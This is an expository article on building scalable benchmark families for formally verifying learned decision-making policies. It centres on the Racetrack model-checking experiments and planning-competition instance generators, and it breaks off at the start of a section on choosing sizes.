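# Designing scalable benchmark families for formally verifying learned decision makers

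## Learned policies, verification and benchmark families

A learned decision maker is a program, today usually a neural network, that has been trained to choose a sequence of actions as a situation unfolds. A network that steers a car is one example. Its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights, and an engineer who reads them learns almost nothing about what the car will do in an untested situation. Simulated drives help, but a thousand safe ones do not guarantee that the next will be safe. A formal verification tool, or verifier, takes a description of the network, often a description of its surroundings, and a precisely worded requirement. It then tries to prove mathematically that the requirement holds in every case, or to bound how often it fails.

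Researchers judge verifiers on benchmarks, shared collections of test problems. A single problem shows only whether a tool can solve it. A benchmark family contains many problems built from one template, with size and complexity increasing in steps, so it also shows where a tool starts to fail. Designing such a family for learned decision makers has proved hard. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) proposed one in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, and wrote that nobody yet understood what a "formal, meaningful, extensible, and scalable testbed" might look like. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) observed in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* that most work on neural networks looked at single decisions, such as the classification of one image. A decision maker such as a driver makes a sequence of decisions,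 each of which changes the situation it faces next.

### From decision process to Markov chain

The usual model for such sequences is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, and a transition function *T*. For each state *s* and each action *a* available there, *T*(*s*, *a*) is a probability distribution over the next state. Labels such as "goal" or "collision" mark the states that matter. Many definitions also include a reward for each action. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) points out that training needs this reward but verification does not.

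A policy is a function π that maps each state to one of the actions available in it. It is often called a controller when its output is a continuous signal, such as a steering angle. When a policy makes every choice, the system moves from state *s* to a next state drawn from *T*(*s*, π(*s*)). This purely random process is called the induced Markov chain.

A three-state example is enough to show the step from one to the other. A car starts in the state Road and can end in Goal or Crash, where it stays forever. In Road, it has two actions.

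| Action in Road | Next: Road | Next: Goal | Next: Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| slow | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The crash probability depends on the action, so the MDP alone does not determine it. A policy that always selects "fast" deletes the lower row, and the remaining chain crashes with probability 0.10. A policy that always selects "slow" deletes the upper row. Its crash probability *p* satisfies *p* = 0.01 + 0.49*p*, because the car can crash at once or return to the road and face the same risk again. This gives *p* = 0.01/0.51, or about 0.0196, which is the lowest crash probability any policy can achieve in this MDP. A probabilistic model checker is a program that computes such values by solving equations over all states. It can find the optimum without using any network, and Gross uses optima of this kind as the reference for neural policies.

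In practice, a network can pick an action that is not available in the current state. Gros and colleagues then send the system into an extra "stalled" state to make the defect visible. The tool COOL-MC, which Gross uses, instead substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. The same network in the same MDP can therefore induce two different Markov chains with different crash probabilities, even though both probabilities are computed correctly. A benchmark has to specify which rule to use so that results on it can be compared.

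### Three questions for a verifier

An open-loop property is a statement about what a network, taken on its own, outputs for a set of inputs. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. The network must not select "forward" for any sensor reading within a small distance of the nominal one. "Proved" means the property holds for all of the infinitely many readings in the set. "Refuted" means the verifier has found a counterexample, here a reading for which the network selects "forward". "Unknown" means the verifier ran out of time or its bounds on the output were too loose to decide.

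A closed-loop property describes how a policy and its environment behave together over time, for instance that no run from a given set of starting states ever enters a collision state. For each time step, verifiers typically compute a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can be in. If none of these sets contains a collision state, the property holds. If one does, the property may still hold, because the real system may never enter the collision states in that set. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) therefore label such a result inconclusive in *Closing the Loop*. Refuting the property requires an actual run that ends in a collision.

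Neither kind of property implies the other in general. A robot that never drives at an obstacle straight ahead can still manoeuvre itself into a corner with no safe action left, and a network can misbehave on inputs that never arise in operation. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug dosing, describes a method called VerSAILLE that connects the two by deriving an open-loop specification from a set of control decisions already proven safe for all time. Any network that meets the specification inherits the guarantee, so the hard reasoning about time happens only once, before the network is considered.

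In an environment with random disturbances, "never collides" is often false for every policy, so the useful requirement is a bound on the probability of failure, such as a collision probability of at most 0.01. The requirement is then proved if the probability in the induced Markov chain is within the bound, and refuted if it is outside. A single crash does not refute it, because the bound allows some crashes. When the chain is too large to analyse exactly, statistical model checking estimates the probability from simulated runs and reports an interval with a stated confidence. If the whole interval lies on one side of the bound, the requirement is judged to hold or fail at that confidence. If the bound falls inside the interval, the result is inconclusive.

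A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, though its "true" is weak evidence that the property holds. Soundness has a weaker meaning for statistical methods. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) requires that the interval contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level. It reports that many existing tools do not meet this requirement, often because they rely on textbook approximations that fail for some probabilities.

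Achieving both soundness and completeness is computationally hard or impossible, depending on the question. Open-loop checking is NP-hard for networks of ReLU neurons, which output the larger of zero and their input, so no known method is fast in every case. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) states that the closed-loop question is undecidable when the surroundings follow non-linear dynamics, meaning that no algorithm can settle every instance. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) proves that even with linear dynamics and a ReLU controller, it is undecidable whether the system always settles back to rest. Most tools are sound but return "unknown" in some cases.

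Those results reflect the verification tool more than the policy. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) reports that combining the answers of several verification engines left far fewer unknown results than any single engine did on the same policies. Szász and colleagues stress that even a verified network can behave differently once deployed, because the proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds numbers and performs operations in an order that depends on the hardware.

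### Why one size number says little

At least five factors increase the computation needed for verification: network size, the number of state variables, the time horizon, randomness and the precision of the answer. Network size matters because each ReLU neuron can be on or off, and an exact method may have to consider combinations of these modes. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, small by current standards, allows up to 2<sup>128</sup> combinations. Verifiers avoid checking most of these individually by bounding many cases at once and splitting only where the bounds are too loose, a procedure known as branch and bound, but the worst case remains exponential.

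The number of states grows in a similar way as state variables are added or take more values. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) model a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives. With two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and the raven two steps away, the MDP has 90 states. The full game, with four kinds and four pieces of each, has about 22,500.

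Longer time horizons make verification harder because each step starts from the previous step's approximation and adds its own error. *Vancomycert* gives this as the reason closed-loop verifiers of this type stop at finite horizons. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) varies the number of inputs, layers and time steps separately, which is the clearest way to separate their effects. At 100 inputs, the standard method it used for comparison produced bounds too wide to be useful.

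Randomness makes every run branch, so an exact checker has to handle all the outcomes and their probabilities. Simulation avoids storing them: its memory use can stay constant however many states there are. Its cost depends on precision instead, that is, on how small an error the user will accept in the estimate. A classical bound that Budde and colleagues discuss requires

*k* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

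runs to estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being wrong. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 that is 18,445 runs. Halving ε takes four times as many. In the three-state example, the slow policy crashes with probability 0.0196, and against a limit of 0.02 the margin is about 0.0004. An estimate that fine takes some 12 million runs by this formula, for a model with three states. (Sharper methods need fewer when the probability is close to 0 or 1.)

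The axes also interact with the choice of tool. Akinwande and colleagues ran their verifier CLIPPER and several others, including CORA, on closed-loop problems from an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, handles networks both alone and as controllers.

| Problem | State variables | Time steps | CLIPPER (seconds) | CORA (seconds) |
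|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | inconclusive | inconclusive |

The airplane property is false, so that row gives the time CLIPPER took to compute the reachable sets. The two navigation problems have the same number of variables and steps, yet CLIPPER took eight times as long on one as on the other, and CORA took 36 times as long. Neither tool solved docking, which has four variables, but CLIPPER computed the reachable sets for the airplane, which has twelve, in under 15 seconds. Cruise control was far easier than the unicycle for CLIPPER but harder for CORA. Akinwande and colleagues suspect the cause is geometry, which the number of variables and steps doesn't capture.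 When a vehicle turns, its reachable set rotates, and CLIPPER encloses that set in boxes with fixed orientation, which fit a rotated shape badly.

### Parameters and features

An instance is one verification question, consisting of a policy or network, a property, a time limit and, if needed, a model of the environment. A benchmark family is a set of instances generated from one template. Its instances differ in parameters, which are numbers that change the problem's size or difficulty but not its kind, and in features, which are new elements the designer can switch on or off.

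Suppose a vehicle has to cross a 10 by 10 grid from one corner to the opposite one, moving one cell at a time horizontally or vertically, without hitting the boundary. Its position is the whole state, so there are 100 states. Doubling the side of the grid changes a parameter and raises the number of states to 400, but the actions and the property stay the same, and the network still receives two numbers. The change also affects a second axis, the length of the shortest route, which grows from 18 moves to 38. If the time limit stayed at 30 moves, the task would become impossible.

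A second vehicle that moves at random on the same 10 by 10 grid is a new feature. The state has to record both positions, which gives 10,000 combinations. The network needs two more inputs, so the old one no longer fits, and there is a new way to fail. A 100 by 100 grid with one vehicle also has 10,000 states, but success there is almost no evidence of success in traffic. Once the template includes traffic, the number of other vehicles can also be a parameter.

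Good documentation makes such changes traceable. In *The Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set*, Hartmanns, Klauck and colleagues present a public collection of probabilistic models. They record each model's parameters and their permitted values, and propose settings with the resulting state counts and reference results. Some parameters enlarge the state space, while others only extend a time limit in the property.

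### Requirements that conflict

A good benchmark family needs a formal model, instances that the designer can scale, results that are comparable across tools, and some resemblance to the systems people care about. Meeting all four requirements at once is difficult.

It is hard to make a benchmark both exact and realistic when the policy relies on sensors. A proof needs a model that specifies every possible outcome, which is easy for positions on a grid and very hard for camera images. Gros and colleagues give their network the exact state and leave image-processing networks to future work. It is also hard to increase problem size in a controlled way, because a larger map may call for a newly trained network, and then policy quality changes too. Such changes can alter verification results. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, some queries that had been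 safe at one stage of training became unsafe after further training.

Fewer tools can also compete on richer problems. Two older verifiers supported only four of the 12 instances that Akinwande and colleagues used, mostly because they accept only ReLU networks. The researchers also replaced continuous time with discrete steps, following the competition organizers' guidelines. This limited the comparison to tools that can work in discrete time, and the researchers caution that performance in continuous time does not automatically transfer to discrete time.

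Baier, Christakis and colleagues (2020), in *Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions*, propose starting with a deliberately simple model and removing its simplifications one at a time. Their first model is Racetrack, a driving game on a grid, which they concede is "arguably very far away from the true challenges of automated driving". They would first add fuel, road conditions and traffic, then finer grids, continuous motion, a view from inside the vehicle and incomplete information. A finite MDP can represent fuel and traffic if it has more states, but it cannot represent continuous motion. From that step on, the family loses the exact reference values that a finite-state model checker could supply for its smaller members.

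## Controlled scaling experiments on Racetrack

Racetrack began as a pen-and-paper game. Players draw a track on squared paper and move their cars from square to square, changing speed by at most one square per turn in each direction. Martin Gardner wrote about it in *Scientific American* in 1973. In 1995 Andrew Barto, Steven Bradtke and Satinder Singh used it as a test problem for planning algorithms, with one car and controls that sometimes fail. In 2020 Gros and colleagues at Saarland University modeled the game in a language that model checkers can read and used neural networks to control the car.

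They later enlarged one of the maps in steps while keeping the rules the same. Of the work on verifying learned policies discussed so far, this comes closest to a controlled experiment, but each larger map also needed a newly trained policy, so more than the map size changed.

### The rules as a Markov decision process

The state consists of the car's position (*x*, *y*), which is a grid cell, and its velocity (*u*, *v*), the number of cells it moves per step in each direction. In each step the policy picks an acceleration (*a*, *b*). Both *a* and *b* can be −1, 0 or 1, so there are nine actions. The acceleration changes the velocity, and the new velocity changes the position:

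*u*′ = *u* + *a*, *v*′ = *v* + *b*, *x*′ = *x* + *u*′, *y*′ = *y* + *v*′

The model imitates a slippery road by making each acceleration fail with a fixed probability, which is 20% in many of the experiments. When an acceleration fails, the car keeps its old velocity for that step. The car crashes if it leaves the grid or its path touches a wall cell, and it finishes if its path touches a goal cell first.

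The car's path also needs a definition, because a fast car crosses several cells in a single move. *Details of the Racetrack Jani Model appearing in “Deep Statistical Model Checking”*, by Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, divides the straight line from the old position to the new one into as many equal steps as the larger of the horizontal and vertical speeds, and rounds each point to the nearest cell.

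Suppose a wall fills column 10 and the car is at (4, 10), moving towards the wall with velocity (2, 0). The policy speeds up once and then brakes. The column for the second move assumes that the first acceleration worked.

| | Move 1 | Move 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position before | (4, 10) | (7, 11) |
| Velocity before | (2, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Chosen acceleration | (+1, +1) | (−1, +1) |
| If it works (80%) | velocity (3, 1), through (5, 10) and (6, 11) to (7, 11) | velocity (2, 2), through (8, 12) to (9, 13) |
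| If it fails (20%) | velocity (2, 0), through (5, 10) to (6, 10) | velocity (3, 1), through (8, 11) and (9, 12) into the wall at (10, 12) |

The car will crash whatever the outcome of the second move, although the move appears to carry a 20% risk. At (9, 13) the car has a horizontal speed of 2. Braking can reduce that only to 1, and one more cell takes the car into the wall. The mistake was the first acceleration, six cells from the wall. If that acceleration had failed, the car would have been at (6, 10) with a horizontal speed of 2 and could still have stopped in time. A check of single decisions would probably pass both moves, because accelerating six cells from a wall and braking close to one both seem reasonable.

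Small differences in these rules make results hard to compare, because two studies can use the same Racetrack map but report crash probabilities for different problems. An older version of the path rule always used the horizontal speed as the number of steps, so a car with velocity (1, 4) was checked only at the cell where it landed and could pass through a wall on the way. The noise also varies. In the Racetrack simulator from *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2018), a failed action is replaced by a random one, and the vehicle can also break down.

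### One array per track

The Saarland group removed this ambiguity for its own experiments by publishing the model in JANI, a file format for probabilistic models. *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (Klauck, 2022) describes the three main parts of a JANI model: a list of variables, a network of automata, and the properties to check. An automaton consists of locations connected by edges. Each edge has a condition for taking it and one or more outcomes, each with a probability and new values for the variables. Several model checkers read JANI directly, including Storm and the Modest Toolset.

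The Racetrack file contains two automata. The first moves the vehicle and stores its position, its velocity, and two Boolean variables that record whether it has crashed and whether it has reached the goal. It has one edge for each of the nine accelerations. After each move, it sends the old and new positions to the second automaton, which checks the cells on the path and returns "valid", "crash" or "goal".

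The track is a constant two-dimensional array that the second automaton looks up. Files for different tracks differ only in this array, so a designer can draw a new map without changing the rules of motion, and anyone can confirm this by comparing two files. An exact model checker and a simulator can also read the same file, so the exact optimum and the estimate for a network refer to the same model. CPEC's *Racetrack Variants*, a page from the German research centre behind much of this work, lists further settings that scripts can change: the noise, the starting cell, the starting velocity, and whether the car has to park on the goal line.

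A precise file can still contain a mistake. Klauck describes how the group noticed that cars starting with a velocity straight into a wall did not crash. The cause was a wrong initial value in the vehicle automaton, which had slipped in when the group modified the model to extract more data. The usual analysis would have missed it, because it starts every car at rest. (Racetrack was also not yet part of the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, the public collection of such models, when Klauck wrote.)

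### Deep statistical model checking

Gros and colleagues call their method deep statistical model checking. It estimates how well a network drives by simulating the Markov chain that the network induces, and it works as follows:

1. The researchers train a network with ordinary machine learning software and export its weights.
2. They load the JANI model, choose a starting state, and choose a property, such as reaching the goal without crashing first.
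3. The simulator, a program called modes, gives the current state to the network and receives an action.
4. If the model allows this action, modes draws the random outcome and moves to the next state. If it does not, the run goes to the "stalled" state and stays there.
5. The run continues until the property is decided or it reaches 10,000 steps.
6. modes repeats the simulation until the estimated probability is within 0.01 of the true value with 95% confidence.

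The group repeats this from every cell of the track, with the car initially at rest, and colours each cell by the result. This heat map shows where on the track the network drives well.

For the fourth step, Gros and colleagues rejected the easier fix of taking the highest-ranked action that the model allows, because it would hide the defect. *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Gros, Höller and colleagues, 2020) describes all nine accelerations as available in every state, so the decision should matter little on Racetrack. It matters more for models in which some actions are sometimes impossible.

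Earlier statistical model checkers could also simulate MDPs, but many of them picked actions at random when the model left a choice open. On Racetrack, a random driver reaches the goal with a probability below 0.1 from everywhere except right at the goal line, so we can learn almost nothing about a trained driver from such a result.

The method uses only the network's output for each state, which took 1 to 4 milliseconds to compute in these experiments. As Mazouni and colleagues point out, it also needs an executable formal model of the environment. The networks here had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and took 15 inputs: position, velocity, the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and three measures of the distance to the goal. A larger network would slow down each call, but would not make the analysis harder in the way it would for a tool that analyzes individual neurons. The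 experiments therefore do not test network size as a source of difficulty, and Gros and colleagues list it among the dimensions still to be evaluated.

### How many runs one cell needs

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, the worst case is the 18,445 runs worked out in the previous section, which are enough whatever the true probability is. Most cells need far fewer, because the outcome of a run is often easy to predict. If the car reaches the goal with probability *p*, the variance of a single run is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. A textbook approximation puts the number of runs at

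*k* ≈ 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.01²

This gives about 9,600 runs for *p* = 0.5, about 3,460 for *p* = 0.9, and about 380 for *p* = 0.99. The approximation is unreliable near 0 and 1, as Budde and colleagues warn for such formulas, but it shows that a cell just before the finish line takes far fewer runs to analyse than a cell before a difficult bend.

The published counts on the three original maps range from fewer than 512 runs in the easiest cells to more than 16,000 in the hardest. In a related analysis, one starting configuration took 18,270 runs, just short of the worst case. The tool modes offers three statistical methods with different stopping rules, and Gros and colleagues do not specify which one produced their counts, so anyone comparing another tool with these numbers has to rerun modes first.

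The heat maps also look more precise than the estimates are. In Klauck's maps of crash probability, the safest colour stands for values below 0.002, but the error bound is 0.01, so a cell in that colour could have a true crash probability of 0.01. The 95% confidence also holds only for each cell separately, so on a map with 500 road cells, up to 25 estimates can be expected to miss by more than 0.01. These problems matter little for finding large weak areas, but they would matter for certifying that a policy almost never crashes.

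### Failures that training scores did not show

The experiments used three maps from the 1995 work, called Barto-small, Barto-big and Ring. Gros and colleagues trained their networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and receives rewards. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, and crashing lost between 20 and 50. Each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 1%, so faster routes scored higher. The usual measure of progress in training is the average return, or score per attempt, but the group found several cases in which it was misleading.

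In the first experiment, they took a network trained on Barto-big with 20% noise and tested it with 50%. They also used an exact model checker to compute the best possible result at 50% noise, and found that even the optimal policy did not always reach the goal. The network came close to this optimum only near the finish line and did much worse elsewhere. More noise helped in one small area near the start. Klauck reports that the probability of reaching the goal from there rose from below 25% to between 25% and 50%, because the noise pushed the car out of a region where the network had learned to drive in circles or stop.

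An advantage of a small formal model is that the exact optimum is available for comparison. A low success rate at 50% noise could otherwise mean either that the network is bad or that the road is impossible. The difference between the two maps isolates the network's own shortfall. The comparison is slightly unfair to the network, because the optimal policy is optimal for 50% noise and the network never trained under those conditions. *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* makes the general point that each vehicle setting has its own best policy. The test measures how well a policy copes with a changed road. Finding out how much of the gap better training could close would require another network trained at 50% noise.

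The second case concerned the choice of starting points. On the Ring map, the car can reach the goal through the top or the bottom. The group trained one network only from the start line and another from random points all over the map. The first network needed about 17,000 attempts to reach the goal for the first time, and it happened to take the bottom route. Training then reinforced that route, and the network never learned to drive in the top part of the map. Its learning curve shows a late but steep rise in the return and doesn't reveal this failure. The two networks' curves also aren't comparable, because random starts are on average closer to the goal and lose fewer points to delay.

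In the third case, more training made part of the policy worse. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training attempts on Barto-big, the return rose slightly and so did the overall probability of reaching the goal, but in an area near the start of the track that probability fell below 0.25. An engineer who picks the network with the highest return would therefore pick the later one, despite its poor performance in that area.

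The standard heat maps cannot show the effect of starting velocity, because the car always starts at rest. Klauck describes TraceVis, a visualization tool for which the group ran the analysis on Barto-small with 25 starting velocities. From one position just before the last bend, the network usually reached the goal, but with two of the velocities it tended to cut the corner and crash, although neither pointed straight into the wall. Computing the data for this map took 17 hours on 25 virtual machines, which explains why this analysis is not routine.

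The training method also matters. Gros, Höller and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert, in this case a search algorithm that always finds a shortest route. The networks trained by imitation took more risks, even though the expert's examples were perfect. Shortest routes pass very close to walls, which is fine for a driver who never errs but dangerous for a network that copies the expert only approximately. A benchmark instance therefore has to include the network's weights, even when the map and noise are fixed.

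### Raising the size of the map

For the scaling study, the group enlarged the Barto-big map by a scaling factor *N*, replacing each cell with a square of *N* by *N* cells. The original map has 30 by 33 cells. The largest version, with *N* = 5, has 150 by 165 cells, and its MDP has almost 150 million states. The group used 10% noise this time, which according to Klauck kept the task manageable on the large maps.

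The larger versions keep the shape of the track, and Gros and colleagues describe them as finer discretizations of it, but they also weaken the car's acceleration relative to the track. Only the array changes, so the car can still change its speed by just one cell per step, and the cells are now smaller. A car that starts at rest and accelerates at every step covers 1, 2, 3 and more cells in successive steps, so it needs 8 steps for a straight of 30 cells. At *N* = 5, the same straight has 150 cells and takes 17 steps. Driving the larger maps therefore takes more decisions, with more chances for an acceleration to fail.

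The computing time per starting cell grew linearly with *N* because each run had more steps to simulate. The number of runs per cell hardly grew. It ranged from roughly 1,000 to 5,000 and varied more between individual networks than between map sizes. This matches the theory of statistical model checking, in which the effort depends on the length and variance of the runs and not directly on the number of states.

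"Linear" here means linear in *N*, which measures the side of the map, while the number of cells grows with *N*². A complete heat map at *N* = 5 has 25 times as many starting points as the original, and each one takes longer. If the time per cell grows in proportion to *N*, the time for the whole map grows with *N*³. The scaling study took 158,377 processing hours, or about 18 years on a single processor. The runs are independent and easy to split between machines, but few groups could repeat the full study. A benchmark family meant for others to use therefore needs a smaller standard selection of starting cells.

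### Easy, hard, easy

The group also measured how the effort changes during training. It saved and analysed networks after every 5,000 training attempts, up to 25,000 for *N* = 1 and 45,000 for *N* = 2. Barely trained and well-trained networks took little time to analyse, while half-trained ones took the most. The same pattern appeared at other map sizes.

The variance formula explains most of this pattern. A beginner nearly always crashes, so *p* is close to 0, and its runs are also short. An expert nearly always reaches the goal, so *p* is close to 1. For agents in between, *p* is closer to 0.5, where the variance is highest, so the simulator needs many runs to estimate the probability accurately.

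The pattern also holds within a single map. At *N* = 3, Gros and colleagues compared a good network with a bad one. Klauck adds that both had the same amount of training but different settings. Near the start line, the bad network was quicker to analyse because it soon crashed. In the first bend, it only sometimes got through, and in places it took more than ten times as long to analyse as the good network.

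A verifier's running time on a policy depends on the policy's skill, and the relation is not monotonic. This makes benchmarks harder to design, since a tool may look fast because it was given a very poor policy. Baier and colleagues describe a verifier that does not use sampling. It analyses a program and its neural network together and tries to prove that the car eventually reaches the goal. On the same kind of track, the starting cells for which it found a proof also depended on how well the network had been trained, so the variance formula cannot explain the effect there.

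### Separating size from skill

A network trained on the original map cannot simply be reused on a larger one, because its inputs include coordinates and distances in cells, which take new values when the map grows. The group therefore trained new networks for each *N*. This makes policy quality a confounder, since it changes with map size and also affects the running time. If the analysis takes longer at *N* = 5, the cause may be the larger map or a weaker policy.

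Gros and colleagues knew this and took several precautions. They first studied the effect of training, then compared only networks of similar overall quality, judged by the return and, Klauck adds, by the results of deep statistical model checking. They trained five networks for each *N* and reported the fastest, slowest and average analysis times. They averaged over all cells so that a larger number of starting points would not distort the comparison. They repeated the study with weaker networks that reached only 20% or 50% of the best return. They also repeated the analysis several times on the same network and found negligible differences, which rules out chance in the simulation as an important cause.

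These measures partly worked. The linear growth in time per cell also appeared at the other training levels, and longer runs explain it convincingly. The claim about the number of runs is weaker, because with only five networks per size, and differences between networks larger than any trend, a moderate increase with *N* could easily go unnoticed. Gros and colleagues call the results for the networks at 50% less conclusive. When they compared *N* = 2 with *N* = 5 cell by cell, they traced every area with a large difference in running time to one of the two networks driving badly there, even though the two had equal average performance.

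Return is also a poor measure for comparing networks across map sizes, because it falls with every step of delay. A network that always reaches the goal in 20 steps earns about 83 points, while one that always takes 40 steps earns about 68, though both are perfectly reliable. If a designer picks networks with equal returns on a small and a large map, the one on the small map will tend to drive worse. Klauck's additional check presumably caught the worst mismatches. Matching networks directly on their probability of reaching the goal, ideally region by region, would avoid the problem.

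The group already had another possible remedy, a simple controller they had written by hand to compare the effort for networks with that for conventional software. It heads for the nearest goal cell, keeps its speed low enough to stop before a wall, and follows the wall when the direct way is blocked. None of these rules depends on the size of the map, so the same controller could drive at every *N* without any training. It is a riskier driver than the networks and took more runs to analyse on the original maps, but comparing its scaling curve with theirs would show how much of the growth is unrelated to learning. Its success rate might still change with *N*, even though its rules would stay the same.

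Two accounts of the same work show how much crash probabilities depend on the individual network. The journal article by Gros and colleagues reports crash probabilities above 0.5 on significant parts of Barto-big, while Klauck's dissertation, from the same year, describes the best network on that map as relatively safe, with crash probabilities mostly below 0.1. Both use the same map, noise and network architecture, so the difference most likely comes from the trained weights. For the original experiments, CPEC's *Deep Statistical Model Checking* lists the final weights among the published files, together with the training scripts and logs. Others can therefore run a new tool on the same networks, which is a much better basis for comparison than training similar ones from instructions.

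### The simplifications as a plan

Gros and colleagues acknowledge what Racetrack leaves out. There is only one vehicle, and it needs no sensors because it knows its exact position and speed. There are no speed limits or other traffic rules, fuel consumption does not matter, weather and road conditions are the same everywhere, and the grid is coarse. As in the plan of Baier and colleagues, removing a simplification adds a feature to the benchmark family, and a designer who adds features one at a time can see how much harder each one makes verification.

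A second version of the model already has some of these features: fuel tanks of different sizes, engines with different limits on speed and acceleration, and three surfaces (ice, sand and tarmac), each with its own noise level. The fuel level is a new part of the MDP's state, so it multiplies the number of states. The surface depends only on the position, so it adds no states, but it makes the risk vary along the track. The engine mostly changes the limits of existing variables.

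The group built this version to find out which combination of engine and tank gives the best travel time, crash risk and fuel use on a given track. The neural network experiments described above all used the simple version, so the scaling study didn't cover any of the family's optional features. Whether the time per cell still grows linearly when a network also has to manage its fuel is an open question that could be tested with the existing tools.

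It is less clear how far Racetrack has been extended to traffic and limited sensing. In 2020 Baier and colleagues reported that they were developing a separate model, Lanechange, in which a car overtakes slower vehicles on a multi-lane road and sees only a limited area around itself. Two years later, Gros and colleagues still listed other vehicles and camera-like views as future extensions, and said they were starting with speed limits and random obstacles. CPEC's *Racetrack*, an undated project page, states that the benchmark now includes traffic, continuous motion, planes and drones. However, it names no publication for the traffic version, and the centre's list of variants contains only the simple model and the one with fuel, engines and surfaces. Other researchers cannot compare their tools on the traffic version until a model with documented rules and results is available.

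*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), which is outside this family, gives an idea of what the step would involve. It uses a different simulated race track, with two lanes and other vehicles. The network steers using two grids, one marking other vehicles and one marking the road, which cover 18 metres in each direction in steps of 3 metres. Position, speed and heading are continuous, so there is no exact optimum to compare the network with. The data come from simulated drives from 100 random starting points, in one familiar scenario and four unfamiliar ones. This setup is closer to real driving than anything in the Racetrack scaling study, but it could not have shown whether failures were due to the network or to an impossible task, as the 50% noise test did. Evidence on whether such results carry over to an actual vehicle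 has to come from other work, such as a later case study with a physical racing car.

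## Planning and probabilistic model-checking competitions

The Racetrack scaling study increased one parameter, the scaling factor of the map. Researchers in automated planning have built benchmark families with several such parameters since the 1990s, because their competitions need a steady supply of test problems. These competitions usually test planners, which are programs that search for actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. The same methods for building families can also produce test problems for trained policies.

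### Domains and generators

The International Planning Competition, which began in 1998, gives each planner two files. The domain file contains the rules: the types of object, the facts that can be true of them, and the actions with their conditions and effects. The instance file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. One domain file works with any number of instance files, so a designer can enlarge a task without changing the rules. The track array in Racetrack's JANI model serves the same purpose.

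A generator is a small program that writes instance files from a few numbers. In Logistics, a domain from the first competition, trucks carry packages within cities and airplanes carry them between cities. The generator takes the number of cities *c*, locations per city *s*, airplanes *a* and packages *p*, and picks starting positions and destinations at random. Suppose each city has one truck and one airport. A truck can be at *s* places, an airplane at *c* airports, and a package at any location or in any vehicle. This gives

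*s*<sup>*c*</sup> × *c*<sup>*a*</sup> × (*cs* + *c* + *a*)<sup>*p*</sup>

states. Starting from a tiny instance, doubling each number in turn has very different effects:

| Instance | Cities | Locations per city | Airplanes | Packages | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 392 |
| Twice the airplanes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1,024 |
| Twice the locations | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3,872 |
| Twice the cities | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10,816 |
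| Twice the packages | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 19,208 |

A task with more states is not always harder. In Logistics, finding some delivery plan is easy even for large instances because every move can be undone, but finding a shortest plan is NP-hard. The generator also makes random choices, so two instances with the same four input numbers can differ in difficulty. Designers therefore need to publish the instance files or the random seeds.

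### One domain in several versions

The organizers of the 2004 competition also varied features. In *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2006), Jörg Hoffmann, Stefan Edelkamp and colleagues describe how they started from real applications, such as airport ground traffic and restoring power after a fault. They conceded that drastic simplifications were inevitable.

The organizers of the 2004 International Planning Competition issued most domains in several versions. In Pipesworld, a domain about oil pipelines, pushing a batch of one product into a full pipe pushes another batch out at the far end. One version ignores storage limits at the ends of the pipes and another enforces them. Further versions add durations and deadlines. A planner that cannot handle durations can still compete on the versions without them. If the pipe network and the orders stay the same, the difference in a planner's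 running time between two versions shows how much the added feature slows it down.

Earlier competitions had usually dropped the interesting constraints from problems given to planners with a simple input language. In 2004 the organizers instead compiled many of these constraints, rewriting them in the simple language without changing the problem, so more planners could attempt the full problem. However, compiling can make the files much larger, and in the power supply domain only small networks could be written in the simplest language. Results on a compiled version also depend partly on how well a tool handles the encoding.

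### Choosing the sizes

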